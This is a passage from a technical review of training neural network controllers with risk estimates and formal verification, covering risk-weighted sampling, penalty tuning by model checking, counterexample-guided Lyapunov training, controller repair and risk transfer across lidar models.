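A state's weight is how much the worst possible error increases the risk compared with a perfect estimate. To build the training set, a program draws states at random and keeps each with a probability proportional to its weight. The weight is high when the right push would still save the pendulum, and near zero when the pendulum is about to fall whatever the controller does, even though the risk is then high.

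The experiment limited training to 50 examples. The table gives the mean time to failure in steps, with standard errors over five trials. The maximum is 500 steps.

| How the training states were chosen | Mean time to failure |
|---|---|
| Uniformly | 152 ± 89 |
| By risk, β = 0 | 334 ± 102 |
| By risk, β = 0.2 | 500 ± 0 |
| By risk, β = 0.5 | 404 ± 86 |
| By risk, β = 0.8 | 438 ± 59 |
| By risk, β = 0.99 | 273 ± 65 |

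The main text of the study compares 152 with 500, but 500 is the best of five settings, which average 390. Each setting did better than uniform sampling, although the difference is less than 1.5 standard errors for β = 0 and β = 0.99. Risk-weighted data seem likely to help when examples are scarce, but the results don't show which β is best.

For the aircraft detector, Corso and colleagues weighted the states by expected cost (β = 0), so the 33% reduction in near-collisions came without extra emphasis on the tail. The detector hardly improved overall. On images with the other aircraft placed uniformly, it found 39% of the aircraft, compared with 38% for the baseline, and 77% of its detections were correct, compared with 78%. This fits the explanation that it improved mainly in states where a detection could still prevent a collision.

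Part of the 33% could come from training on images that resembled the test encounters. In both the new images and the test encounters, the other aircraft approached nearly head-on, with relative headings between 120 and 240 degrees, while the baseline's images showed aircraft at random orientations. A third detector, trained on the same headings but without risk weights, would have separated the effect of the headings from that of the risk weights.

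### Starting runs where the controller is weak

Risk-weighted images work because the simulator has the true state behind each image and can supply the right answer for training. In reinforcement learning, nobody knows the right action in advance, but an engineer can still choose where the simulated runs begin.

Deep statistical model checking (DSMC), the simulation-based check from the first section, can supply the information for this choice. According to Mazouni and colleagues, Gros and co-workers put the neural network inside a formal model of the task and let it pick every action in the simulated runs. They tested this on a simplified version of Racetrack, a driving task in which a car must reach a goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. The method treats the network as a black box but requires an executable model of the task, currently in a language called JANI. A toolbox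 called MoGym combines the checks with training.

A training loop could pause at intervals, estimate the success rate from each starting position, and start more of the next runs from the positions with low rates. The learning algorithm would not have to change. But a low success rate can mean either that the controller needs more practice from that position or that no controller could succeed from it. Suppose a controller succeeds in 95% of runs from position A, 60% from B and none from C, where the car is already going too fast to stop before it hits a wall. If the loop allocates runs in proportion to the failure rate, 69% of them start at C, where more training can't help. Corso and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the risk that remains with perfect perception. For a controller, the loop would need a similar reference, such as the success rate of a slow but reliable planner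 from the same position. Without one, the loop could stop choosing a position when several rounds of extra training haven't helped.

Changing the starting positions can even reproduce the CVaR objective. CVaR with tail fraction a is the largest average cost one can get by changing how likely each run is, as long as no run becomes more than 1/a times as likely as before. This is a special case of a theorem that Akella and colleagues use. Suppose there are ten equally likely starting positions and the cost depends only on where the run starts. With a = 0.2, drawing all runs equally from the two worst positions makes each position five times as likely, and the average cost of these runs equals the CVaR. Ordinary training on them therefore reduces the CVaR without differentiating a risk measure.

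With sensor noise, some runs from the two worst positions go well and some runs from the other eight go badly, so the average over the two positions is lower than the CVaR. The worst positions change as the controller learns. If the loop keeps training on an old list, the controller may improve from those positions but get worse elsewhere, so the loop has to repeat the checks. The final test must still draw its starting positions from the original distribution.

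### Letting a model checker set the weight on safety

In reinforcement learning with a safety penalty, the engineer has to choose the size of the penalty. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) instead adjusts the penalty during training, based on the confidence, computed by a model checker, that the controller is safe enough.

Their requirement contains two numbers. A run must satisfy the safety constraint with probability at least p, and the checker must be at least c confident of this. The checker counts s runs that satisfied the constraint and v that violated it. It begins by treating every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After the runs, its belief about the success probability follows a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution, and its confidence C is the share of this distribution above p. The reward then gets the weight

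λ = max(0, C − c) / (1 − c),

and the safety cost gets 1 − λ. As long as the confidence is at or below c, training only tries to reduce violations.

In one experiment, p was 0.85 and c was 0.98. After 20 runs without a violation, C is 1 − 0.85^21, or 96.7%, so λ is still zero. After 40 such runs, C is 99.87% and λ is 0.94, so the additional 20 runs shift the weight from all safety to nearly all reward.

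Belzner and Wirsing train with an evolution strategy. For each update, the algorithm makes 20 copies of the controller, adds random noise to the weights of each copy, and simulates one run with each. It then moves the original weights towards the copies that scored well. The noise is in the weights, so the controller can choose its actions deterministically.

These numbers come from a small experiment in which a simulated agent had to follow a randomly moving particle as closely as possible, but could come within a distance of 0.1 at most once or at most four times, depending on the limit set. Training lasted 60,000 runs. After every 1,000 runs, Belzner and Wirsing froze the controller and checked it separately with up to 1,000 more runs. During training, the share of satisfactory runs settled just above the required 85%. The confidence from the separate checks rose over time, although training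 could still produce controllers that violated the requirement.

They compared this with a simpler rule that uses the observed share of satisfactory runs, p̂, instead of the confidence, and sets λ to (p̂ − p)/(1 − p) when p̂ is above p. Over 12 repetitions, the simpler rule satisfied the constraint more often than necessary and earned less reward. The confidence-based rule therefore earned more reward by giving up safety beyond the required level, which is sensible only if 85% is safe enough.

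Belzner and Wirsing attribute the difference to accounting for uncertainty, but the two rules also have different shapes. When 90% of runs are satisfactory, the simpler rule gives the reward a weight of one third regardless of the number of runs, while the confidence-based rule gives it a weight of almost 1 after 1,000 runs. A steeper version of the simpler rule might have done just as well.

They also tried a grid task in which the agent had to reach a corner while avoiding a randomly moving obstacle. The agent easily exceeded the required 90%, because getting to the corner quickly also left less time for a collision. The task therefore shows little about how to balance reward and safety when they conflict.

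The confidence during training is not a certificate, because the runs come from noisy copies of many successive controllers. Belzner and Wirsing warn that this can make the estimate unreliable. It can also make the estimate slow to react. If 95% of the first 10,000 runs are satisfactory and an update then reduces the rate to 70%, the checker's confidence stays above 98% for about 6,000 more runs, or 300 updates. Counting only recent runs would shorten the delay but make the confidence noisier. The printed pseudocode also miscalculates the number of new violations. It subtracts the running total of satisfactory runs from the batch size, which soon gives a negative number.

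The separate checks on frozen controllers avoid the problem of changing weights, but they stop as soon as the confidence reaches 98%. A controller that satisfies the constraint in just under 85% of runs has a 2% chance of starting with 24 satisfactory runs in a row, which is enough to pass. It can also pass later if it doesn't start this way, so its total chance of passing is above 2%. The 98% holds on average if all success probabilities are equally likely beforehand, but not for every controller.

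This checker also records only whether a run violated the constraint, so its confidence doesn't depend on how bad the violations were. One could instead use the confidence that the CVaR is below zero, computed from the certified bound in the section on guarantees. For the car whose worst runs all have a cost of −0.10, with a cap of 0.30 and a tail fraction of 0.1, the bound is zero when its margin ε is 0.025. That margin corresponds to a confidence of 71% with 1,000 runs and 99.8% with 5,000. This confidence could set λ in the same way, but it would need far more runs than the yes-or-no check.

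### Training on the failures themselves

An engineer can't learn what went wrong from a success rate or a confidence alone. Some testing methods search directly for runs in which the controller fails. Mazouni and colleagues describe one such method, a genetic algorithm, in which a program keeps a population of test scenarios, combines and alters them, runs the controller on each, and carries the most promising ones into the next round. An engineer could then add the failures to the training runs.

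For some failures, the test also supplies the correct answer. DeepRoad, a testing tool for networks that steer from camera images, converts a clear-weather picture of a road into a rainy or snowy one. The network should steer the same way in both, so a large difference counts as a failure. The steering for the clear picture could serve as the training target for the snowy one if the network handled the clear picture correctly. But this covers only single decisions, and the car may also have to slow down on a snowy road.

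Training may fix only the kind of failure that is easiest to find and make others worse. Suppose a car crashes in 10% of its runs, 6% by cutting corners and 4% by drifting into a wall on the straights, and the search finds only the corner crashes. Retraining on these might eliminate them but triple the drifting crashes. A search limited to corners would then find no crashes, although the overall rate would have risen to 12%. Mixing ordinary runs into the training data reduces this danger. To detect the problem, the engineer needs fresh runs from the original distribution, in which both kinds of crash appear at their true rates.

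### Sending the results back to engineers

Verification can also change training by leading engineers to revise their plans. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes one such process, AMLAS-RL. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety case, the safety requirements, the training and test plans, the training itself, verification and deployment. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. If the controller fails a check, the project returns to an earlier stage.

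Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones. The developers trained a controller with DDPG, the algorithm used for some of the racing-car controllers in the first section, and tested it before handing it over. The verification team then ran general tests and harder ones that began 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. They also ran a model checker on a simplified model fitted to 5,000 runs.

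| Check | Reached the goal (at least 60%) | Average time steps in unsafe zones (limit 20) | Collisions (at most 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, 1,000 runs | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| General tests, 500 runs | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Starts near the obstacle, 250 runs | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checker | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets the requirements in general but fails two of them near the obstacle. They advise returning to the stage that sets the training and test plans. They don't report retraining the vehicle, so the example shows how the process finds a weakness but gives no evidence that the feedback fixes it.

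The success rates are also too close to 60% to show clearly whether the true rates reach it. The Beta calculation of Belzner and Wirsing gives only about 64% confidence that the true rate in the general tests is at least 60%. For the starts near the obstacle, the confidence is about 21%, which is low but far from proof that the true rate is below 60%. Confirming with 95% confidence that a rate of 60.8% exceeds 60% would take about 10,000 runs.

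The vehicle must spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Where the average was 23.48, some runs must have broken this limit. The general tests averaged 15.51, but some of their runs could have broken it too. For example, the vehicle could have spent 5 steps in the zones in half of the runs and 26 in the other half. The VaR or CVaR of the time spent in the zones would reveal this.

If the developers retrain, the obvious change is to start more training runs near the obstacle. This could reduce success elsewhere, where the observed rate is only 0.8 points above the requirement. The verification team would also need new secret tests, because the developers would already know one of the old ones.

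Engineers are slower than an automated loop, but they can notice that a requirement is wrong. In the model-checker formulas published by Imrie and colleagues, the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle are swapped. As printed, the formulas require a collision in at least 60% of runs. The reported results show that the team checked the intended property, but an automated loop using the printed formulas would have trained the vehicle to crash. The paper by Akella and colleagues contains a less obvious error. Its text requires all three robots to reach their goals, but its formula takes a maximum over the robots, so it is satisfied when only one does. A search using this formula could pick a controller that gets only one robot to its goal, and a final test with the same formula would pass it.

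## Experiments with verifiers that produce proofs

A formal verifier, which returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer, can replace the simulated runs in a training loop. Several groups have used such loops to train neural network controllers with a proof of stability, mostly for systems with two to four state variables. Unlike a risk estimate, the verifier's feedback contains no probabilities, but these experiments show what happens when verification results guide training over many rounds.

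### The counterexample cycle

Training needs a condition that the verifier can check one state at a time. The Lyapunov function V from the first section supplies one, because it has to decrease at every step:

V( f(x, π(x)) ) − V(x) < 0 for every state x in the region except the target.

Here π is the controller and f gives the next state. In continuous time, the rate of change of V along the trajectory must be negative instead. Training adjusts the networks for π and V until the condition holds at a set of sampled states. The verifier then searches for counterexamples. If it finds any, the next round of training includes them, and the loop ends when the verifier proves that none exist.

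A cycle can be worked through by hand for a system with one state variable. Let the next state be x + x³ + u, with the controller u = −kx, the region from −1 to 1, and V(x) = x². The next state is then (1 − k + x²)·x, so V decreases when the multiplier 1 − k + x² is strictly between −1 and 1.

Suppose training used the states 0.2 and 0.5 and arrived at k = 0.5. The multipliers there are 0.54 and 0.75, so the condition holds at both. The verifier finds the counterexample x = 1, where the multiplier is 1.5 and V rises from 1 to 2.25. The program adds this state to the training set. The change in V there is (2 − k)² − 1, and its slope with respect to k is −2(2 − k), which equals −3 at k = 0.5, so a gradient step of size 0.2 raises k to 1.1. On the second call, the verifier uses the bounds 0 ≤ x² ≤ 1, which hold throughout the region, to show that the multiplier lies between −0.1 and 0.9. Each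 step therefore reduces V to at most 81% of its previous value, which proves that the system settles at zero from every starting state in the region.

For larger systems, the verifier splits the region into boxes and computes an upper bound on the change in V over each box. Close to the target, this can fail even when the controller is correct. On the box from −0.1 to 0.1 in the example, V is between 0 and 0.01 before the step and between 0 and 0.0001 after it. A verifier that bounds the two values separately can't rule out an increase of 0.0001. Most methods therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. The proof then shows that trajectories get close to the target, but not that they reach it.

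The system could also leave the checked region while V is still falling. The guarantee therefore covers only a set of the form V(x) ≤ c inside the region, because a trajectory can't leave such a set without V rising. Researchers compare methods by the size of this set, which is part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system settles at the target.

### Where the counterexamples come from

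Exact verification is slow, so most of these methods find counterexamples with a gradient attack. The attack starts from random states and adjusts each one to increase the change in V, which often leads to a violation. If the attack finds no violation, one may still exist.

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses both kinds of search. Every ten passes of training, an attack adds new violations to the training states. After 500 passes, an exact verifier checks the whole region and adds its own counterexamples if the check fails. The paper calls its training loss the "Lyapunov risk", though it is unrelated to VaR or CVaR. The loss penalizes states where V fails to decrease by a chosen margin or, for some networks, where V is too small.

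The researchers tested six kinds of V on two systems with two state variables each, an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path. They ran each kind five times on each system, with a limit of 15 minutes, and all but one of the 60 runs ended with a proof. The number of rounds depended on the form of V, and a suitable form can replace much of the verifier's feedback. On the pendulum, an ordinary network with an added term that keeps V positive needed 9.4 rounds on average. A network built so that V always stays between two quadratic functions passed on the first call in every run, so the exact verifier's counterexamples never entered its training. A plain quadratic V also passed on the first call in every run, and on the path-following task it led to the largest certified set after the researchers extended the checked region.

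Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, call the exact verifier only after training. Their pendulum has a motor with limited torque, and an unknown disturbance of up to a tenth of that limit acts on it. They prove that the pendulum stays in a certified set whatever the disturbance does, and that its total squared deviation stays below a bound that grows with the total squared disturbance.

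| Method | Certified area (rad·rad/s) | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities, no training | 0.16 | 2 s |
| Neural network verifier, no training | 8.2 | 9 min |
| Same verifier, trained certificate | 10.8 | 36 min |
| Same verifier, trained controller and certificate | 12.5 | 32 min |

The abstract reports a certified region up to 78 times larger, but replacing the older verification method accounts for a factor of 51 before any training. Training both networks contributes the other factor of 1.5. Training the certificate alone enlarges the region by 32%, and training the controller as well enlarges it by another 16%. The attack was nearly as informative as the proof. After training, the attack found no violation in an area of 13.1, and the verifier certified 12.5 of that area.

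The limit on deviation is a loose bound on severity. With this experiment's values, it allows a root-mean-square state of about 7.5 over a long run, with the angle in radians and the speed in radians per second. The guarantee of staying inside the certified set is probably more useful.

The exact verifier has a larger role in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026). It is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, which here states that a state violates the condition. When the solver finds a small box that may contain a violation, the training program samples states around it and trains on those that violate the condition. The program calls the solver only after three searches that require less computation have found no violations.

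Their method also learns the equations of motion from measurements, provided the engineer can list every term that might appear in the equations. For a pendulum, the list could be the speed, the sine of the angle and the torque. Three sufficiently different measurements without noise would then determine the coefficients. When the measurements are noisy, the method requires the condition to hold for every set of coefficients consistent with them. If the list omits a term, such as friction that grows with the square of the speed, the proof applies to a different system from the one measured.

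Hu and colleagues use a separate argument to cover the neighbourhood of the target that the solver leaves out. This argument requires an upper bound on the curvature of the closed-loop dynamics there, for which they use the largest value found at sampled points. The true maximum can be higher, so this part of the certificate is not a strict proof.

### Counterexamples need a good starting point

If the first controller is poor, the cycle can fail because repairing one violation creates others. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a training stage before the cycle.

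That stage relies on a theorem by Zubov, which describes the region of attraction exactly. The theorem uses the distance from the target, raised to a fixed power and added up over the whole trajectory from each starting state. This total is finite if the system settles quickly enough and infinite if it never settles. Applying a function such as tanh to the total gives a value below 1 inside the region of attraction and exactly 1 outside it. Li and colleagues train V to approximate this value, so V also estimates which states the controller can bring to the target. They draw some training states from inside the estimated region and others from where V is close to 1, because uniform sampling would rarely land inside the region. For a cart balancing a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training domain.

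The experiments tested the importance of each part on the cart and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The success rates for the attack and the simulated trajectories were the same on both systems. The column for proofs covers only the cart.

| Training method | Full proof | Attack finds no violation | Simulated trajectories settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
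| Both stages, with random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Counterexample stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In these experiments, training on counterexamples alone never produced a working controller. After the first stage, every simulated trajectory settled, although the attack still found violations. A controller can work even when the Lyapunov condition is violated, since V can rise briefly on a trajectory that later settles. The second stage may therefore have improved the certificate more than the controller. A risk estimate from simulated runs would probably have differed little between the two stages.

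Proofs became much harder to obtain as the number of state variables grew. All five runs on each system passed the checks in the next table.

| System | State variables | Strongest check passed | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simple systems | 2 | Full proof | 3–4 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | Full proof | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Attack, plus a proof that trajectories can't leave a smaller set | 58 hours |
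| Two other aircraft models | 6 | Attack | none |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Simulated trajectories | none |

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, was 30 to 10,000 times faster than the SMT solver dReal on the systems with two state variables, and dReal returned no result for the cart. The continuous-time condition is difficult to verify because it contains many products of two uncertain quantities, which are hard to bound.

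For the quadrotor with 12 state variables, the attack could still find violations after long training. Li and colleagues instead simulated more than a million trajectories, and all of them settled. If the starting states were drawn independently from one distribution, this shows with 95% confidence that at most about three in a million such trajectories fail to settle. Risk verification uses this kind of sampling argument, which gave a strong result here without a proof.

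### Repairing a controller without retraining

Retraining on a counterexample changes weights that also determine the controller's actions in other situations. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, argue that this can introduce new failures, and that the cycle of verifying and retraining isn't guaranteed to end. Blocking the action that leads directly to a collision isn't enough, because a car may already be going too fast to stop. Their method, ReachECO, uses a failed verification to find an earlier point at which a different action would have prevented the failure.

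This approach needs a controller that divides the state space into a finite grid of cells and takes one fixed action in each cell. Kresse and colleagues use a type of network that works this way and compiles exactly into a digital circuit. A repair can then change the action in one cell without affecting the others, which an ordinary network doesn't allow.

Verification moves forward in time and encloses the reachable states in boxes, as in the method of Chaudhury and colleagues. If a box can lead to an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for another action to take in that box. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for two steps, whichever of the possible next states occurs. It continues backwards, adding a step to the required safe period each time, until it finds a solution or reaches the start.

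An invented example illustrates the search. A car is 5 m from a wall and travels 3 m per step. At each step, it first coasts or brakes, then moves. Braking lowers its speed by 1 m per step. Reaching the wall counts as a crash. The original controller always coasts.

| Round | State where verification fails | State where the repair adds braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m away, speed 3 | 5 m away, speed 3 |
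| 2 | 1 m away, speed 2 | 3 m away, speed 2 |
| 3 | 1 m away, speed 1 | 1 m away, speed 1 |

In round 1, the car coasts to 2 m from the wall, where it travels the remaining 2 m even if it brakes. The search goes back a step and finds that braking at 5 m avoids a crash for two steps. Verification resumes with the repaired controller and finds the next failure, whose repair again requires braking one step earlier. In round 3, the car brakes at the last moment and still stops 1 m from the wall. ReachECO also records states from which no action can prevent a crash, such as 2 m from the wall at speed 3, so that later searches can avoid them without exploring them again.

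Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore chooses one action per cell so that all the repairs work together, keeping the actions close to the original ones where possible. If no combination works, the search goes further back.

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO is sound, meaning that any controller it returns is safe for the whole verified period, or forever if the set of reachable states stops growing. They also prove that the procedure always ends, either with a safe controller or with the answer "unknown". Finally, they prove that it is complete, meaning that if some assignment of actions to cells passes the verifier, ReachECO will find one. Completeness holds only if the search tries every action and the constraint solver always finds a solution when there is one. They call the exhaustive search "largely aspirational"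 because there are so many combinations. The verifier can also reject a safe controller if the boxes it uses are too large.

The first test was adaptive cruise control (ACC), in which a car must not hit a car ahead that drives at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe forever. It took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13% of the controllers' actions. The average reward also rose from 2,434 to 3,861. In this version, the search could try only full braking as a repair, which a designer knows to be the right response. A search over 11 actions was feasible only when the cars started at most 30 m apart. At distances of up to 100 m, it would have needed to search 11 or more steps ahead.

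This experiment gives mixed support to the argument against retraining. When Kresse and colleagues specified the unrecoverable states in advance, two retraining loops also ended with a proof, but they changed 97% and 48% of the actions, compared with 8% for ReachECO. A third method, STLGym, did not receive this information and continued reinforcement learning with a reward based on STL robustness values. After 200,000 further steps, none of its controllers was safe in every test run, and some earned much less reward than before. STLGym is the closest of the three to training on risk, but it used a different type of network and was not guided by a verifier.

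In the second test, Docking2D, a spacecraft had to dock safely, which took more than 850 steps. ReachECO certified all three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no change. Another had been safe in all 1,000 test runs, but ReachECO had to change five cells before the proof succeeded. The third was safe in only 76% of runs from the starting region, and ReachECO fixed it by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

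In the third test, Car2D, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, yet verification failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a proof. The simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues point out that the repair may have removed rare failures, or failures that existed only in the verifier's oversized boxes. The 1,000 runs without a violation imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 0.3%, so risk verification at β = 0.9 or 0.99 would have given no reason to change the controller.

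### Training on the verifier's bounds

A verifier's bounds cover a whole box of states, whereas a counterexample is a single state. Training can reduce these bounds directly, as Chaudhury and colleagues do with reachable sets. The simplest method for computing bounds, interval bound propagation, describes a box by its centre c and radius r. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns these into the centre Wc + b and the radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. These formulas have derivatives with respect to the weights, so a training library can compute the gradient of the final bound.

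In a feedback loop, a loose bound can send training in the wrong direction. Let the next state be x + u, with u = −kx and x between −1 and 1. The next state lies within |1 − k| of zero, so k = 1 is best. Interval propagation treats x and u as unrelated, so its bound is 1 + |k|. Training on this bound would reduce k to zero and switch the controller off. A tighter method tracks how both terms depend on x and gives the correct bound.

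Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues showed in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022) that training with tighter bounds can nevertheless produce worse networks. They studied image classifiers that must give the same answer for every small change to an image. Networks trained with simple intervals often had better guarantees than networks trained with tighter bounds, because the tighter bounds change less smoothly as the weights change.

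This happens, for example, in one common tight method. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input can range from −1 to some positive h, the method bounds the output from below with one of two straight lines, whichever fits more closely. For h just below 1, it uses the line that is zero everywhere. For h just above 1, it uses the line equal to the input, which is −1 at the left end. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the bound jump, and the gradient does not reflect this jump.

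Later work has removed part of the paradox. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), Balauca, Müller and colleagues averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smoothed out its jumps. Training with tight bounds then often produced better networks than training with intervals. In *Certified Training: Small Boxes are All You Need* (2023), Müller, Eckert and colleagues computed intervals over a small box around a likely counterexample instead of over the full region. The result is not a valid bound for the full region, but training with it produced better networks, and a separate verifier provided the guarantee afterwards.

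This evidence comes from classifiers, which process each image once. A controller's bounds have to pass through the network and the dynamics at every step, so the trade-off between tightness and smoothness may be different. In one comparison on controllers, Li and colleagues tested a method by Shi, Hsieh and Zhang that trains on bounds over many small boxes. On the cart with the pole, it produced a proof in one run out of five, for a set about 330 times smaller than the one Li and colleagues obtained with their own method. The two methods also used different training states, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training on bounds.

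### Certificates for random systems

A Lyapunov function has to decrease at every step, which is usually impossible to guarantee when random noise disturbs the system. A supermartingale certificate only has to decrease on average. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use such certificates to prove that a controller reaches a target without entering an unsafe set, with probability at least p. Their function V is never negative and satisfies three further conditions:

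- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its current value by at least a fixed amount.

For p = 0.95, V has to be at least 20 at the unsafe states. The argument resembles one about gambling. If a player starts with one token, can't go into debt, and plays a game that is fair or worse, the chance of ever reaching 20 tokens is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, the player's expected holdings would exceed one token, which can't happen in such a game.

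Training follows the counterexample cycle. The verifier checks the third condition on a grid of states, with a safety margin that covers the states between grid points. States that fail go back into the training data. The experiments used systems with two variables. A grid with 100 points per variable would have 10,000 points for a system of that size, but a trillion for a system with six variables.

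If "unsafe" means that the cost Z is above zero, a certificate for p proves that Z is at most zero with probability at least p, so the VaR at level β = p is at most zero. This bound holds for every starting state, and it has no δ because the proof doesn't use sampled trajectories.

A bound on CVaR needs two more ingredients, a largest possible cost b and a safety margin m. Suppose the engineer counts any cost above −m as unsafe and proves that its probability is at most q, where q is smaller than the tail fraction a. In the worst case, a share q of all runs cost b and the rest of the tail costs −m, so

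CVaR(Z) ≤ [ q·b − (a − q)·m ] / a.

For the racing car with b = 0.3 m, m = 0.1 m, a = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the bound is −0.06 m. The bound has the same form as the sampling bound, with the proved probability q in place of the sampling margin ε. It counts every unsafe run at the full cap, however mild the run is, so training V to lower q would not push the controller towards near misses instead of crashes.

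### What carries over to risk-guided training

The results fit what the theory suggests for risk, which is to use plain estimates during training and compute the certified bound only at the end. Junnarkar and colleagues left certification to the end, and in the best runs of Ledesma Martin and Pauli, the exact verifier only confirmed what the attack had already achieved.

The experiments provide much less evidence about whether training on tail risk would make a controller safer, because a counterexample doesn't show how probable or severe a violation is. Suppose a car comes 1 cm too close to a wall from one starting state in a million, and crashes from 5% of the others. Each of these states blocks the proof, and the cycle trains on whichever ones the search finds. A CVaR objective with a = 0.1 would concentrate almost entirely on the crashes. If no controller can avoid every violation, for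 instance because the sensor noise is occasionally extreme, a cycle that requires a proof for every state never finishes, but training on risk can still make the violations rarer and milder.

The experiments also do not cover the kind of system that makes risk verification attractive. All of them needed the system's equations of motion, or a complete list of the terms in those equations, and no full proof covered a system with more than four state variables. In most of the experiments, the controller also received the exact state. The racing car's controller receives only noisy lidar readings, and the underwater vehicle's physics engine is hard to write as equations for a verifier.

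## Transfer tests: whether lower risk in the training model means lower risk outside it

A proof or risk bound holds only for the model used to derive it, so training on risk makes a real car safer only if controllers with lower risk on the nominal model also tend to have lower risk on the car. Cleaveland and colleagues call the difference between the two risks the risk verification gap. They prove a bound on it and measure it for two simulated vehicles.

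### The gap theorem

Suppose the same controller drives two systems from the same starting position and with the same noise, and the two trajectories are never more than Δ apart. The car's robustness value is its smallest distance to a wall minus a constant. Shifting the car by at most Δ changes each distance by at most Δ, so the smallest distance also changes by at most Δ, and the cost of the run rises by at most Δ. If this holds for every pair of runs, then

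risk on the other system ≤ risk on the nominal model + Δ.

The inequality applies to both VaR and CVaR, because adding Δ to every cost raises each risk measure by exactly Δ. It also extends to STL formulas, because the minimum or maximum of several numbers can't change by more than the largest change in any one of them.

The same argument with the two systems swapped shows that the risk can also fall by at most Δ. Suppose controller A's risk on the nominal model is lower than controller B's by c. On the other system, A's risk can be up to Δ higher and B's up to Δ lower, so A is still at least as safe as B if c is at least 2Δ. For example, if the nominal risks are −0.09 and −0.03 m, the difference is 6 cm, so the ranking is certain to hold only if Δ is at most 3 cm.

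An engineer with equations for both systems can calculate Δ from how much each step amplifies a difference. Suppose the other system adds an error of 1 mm at every step. If the closed loop stretches existing differences by 5% per step, the trajectories can be 59 cm apart after 70 steps. If it shrinks them by 5% per step, they are never more than 2 cm apart. Systems that keep differences small are called incrementally input-to-state stable. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that this stability is a strong requirement, and for other systems they estimate Δ from paired simulations.

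### Six racing-car controllers on three lidar models

The six racing-car controllers were trained on the nominal model, in which the lidar returns the true distance along each ray plus some noise. A real lidar ray can also bounce off a reflective surface and give a reading that is far too long, so Cleaveland and colleagues built two more lidar models. The dropped-ray model picks five random rays at the start of each run and drops them throughout. The learned model is a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to imitate lidar scans that the real car had recorded in earlier work.

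They simulated 50,000 runs of every controller with every lidar model. The table gives the risks in metres at β = 0.9.

| Controller | VaR, nominal | VaR, dropped rays | VaR, learned | CVaR, nominal | CVaR, dropped rays | CVaR, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0907 | 0.1113 | 0.1222 | −0.0802 | 0.1518 | 0.1666 |
| 2 | −0.0589 | 0.0840 | 0.0853 | −0.0436 | 0.1259 | 0.1213 |
| 3 | −0.0366 | 0.1649 | 0.1188 | −0.0303 | 0.2008 | 0.1840 |
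| 4 | −0.0905 | 0.0263 | 0.1060 | −0.0791 | 0.1064 | 0.1521 |
| 5 | −0.0668 | 0.0413 | 0.0801 | −0.0562 | 0.0945 | 0.1059 |
| 6 | −0.0498 | 0.0300 | 0.0545 | −0.0435 | 0.0782 | 0.1032 |

Every controller looked safe on the nominal model and unsafe on the other two. Controller 1 had the lowest risk on the nominal model by both measures, but the highest VaR on the learned lidar model. In roughly the worst tenth of its runs on the lidar model, the car came at least 12 cm closer to the wall than the specification allows.

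A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The paper doesn't report any, so the values below are calculated from its risk figures. They compare the ranking on the learned lidar model with the rankings on the other two.

| Model that supplies the ranking | Correlation for VaR | Correlation for CVaR |
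|---|---|---|
| Nominal | −0.37 | −0.09 |
| Dropped rays | 0.60 | 0.94 |

With only six controllers, a random shuffle would give a correlation of −0.37 or lower about a quarter of the time, so the negative values don't show that low nominal risk is harmful. A shuffle would reach 0.60 about 12% of the time and 0.94 less than 1% of the time, so the evidence that risk under the dropped-ray model predicts risk under the learned one is weak for VaR and fairly good for CVaR.

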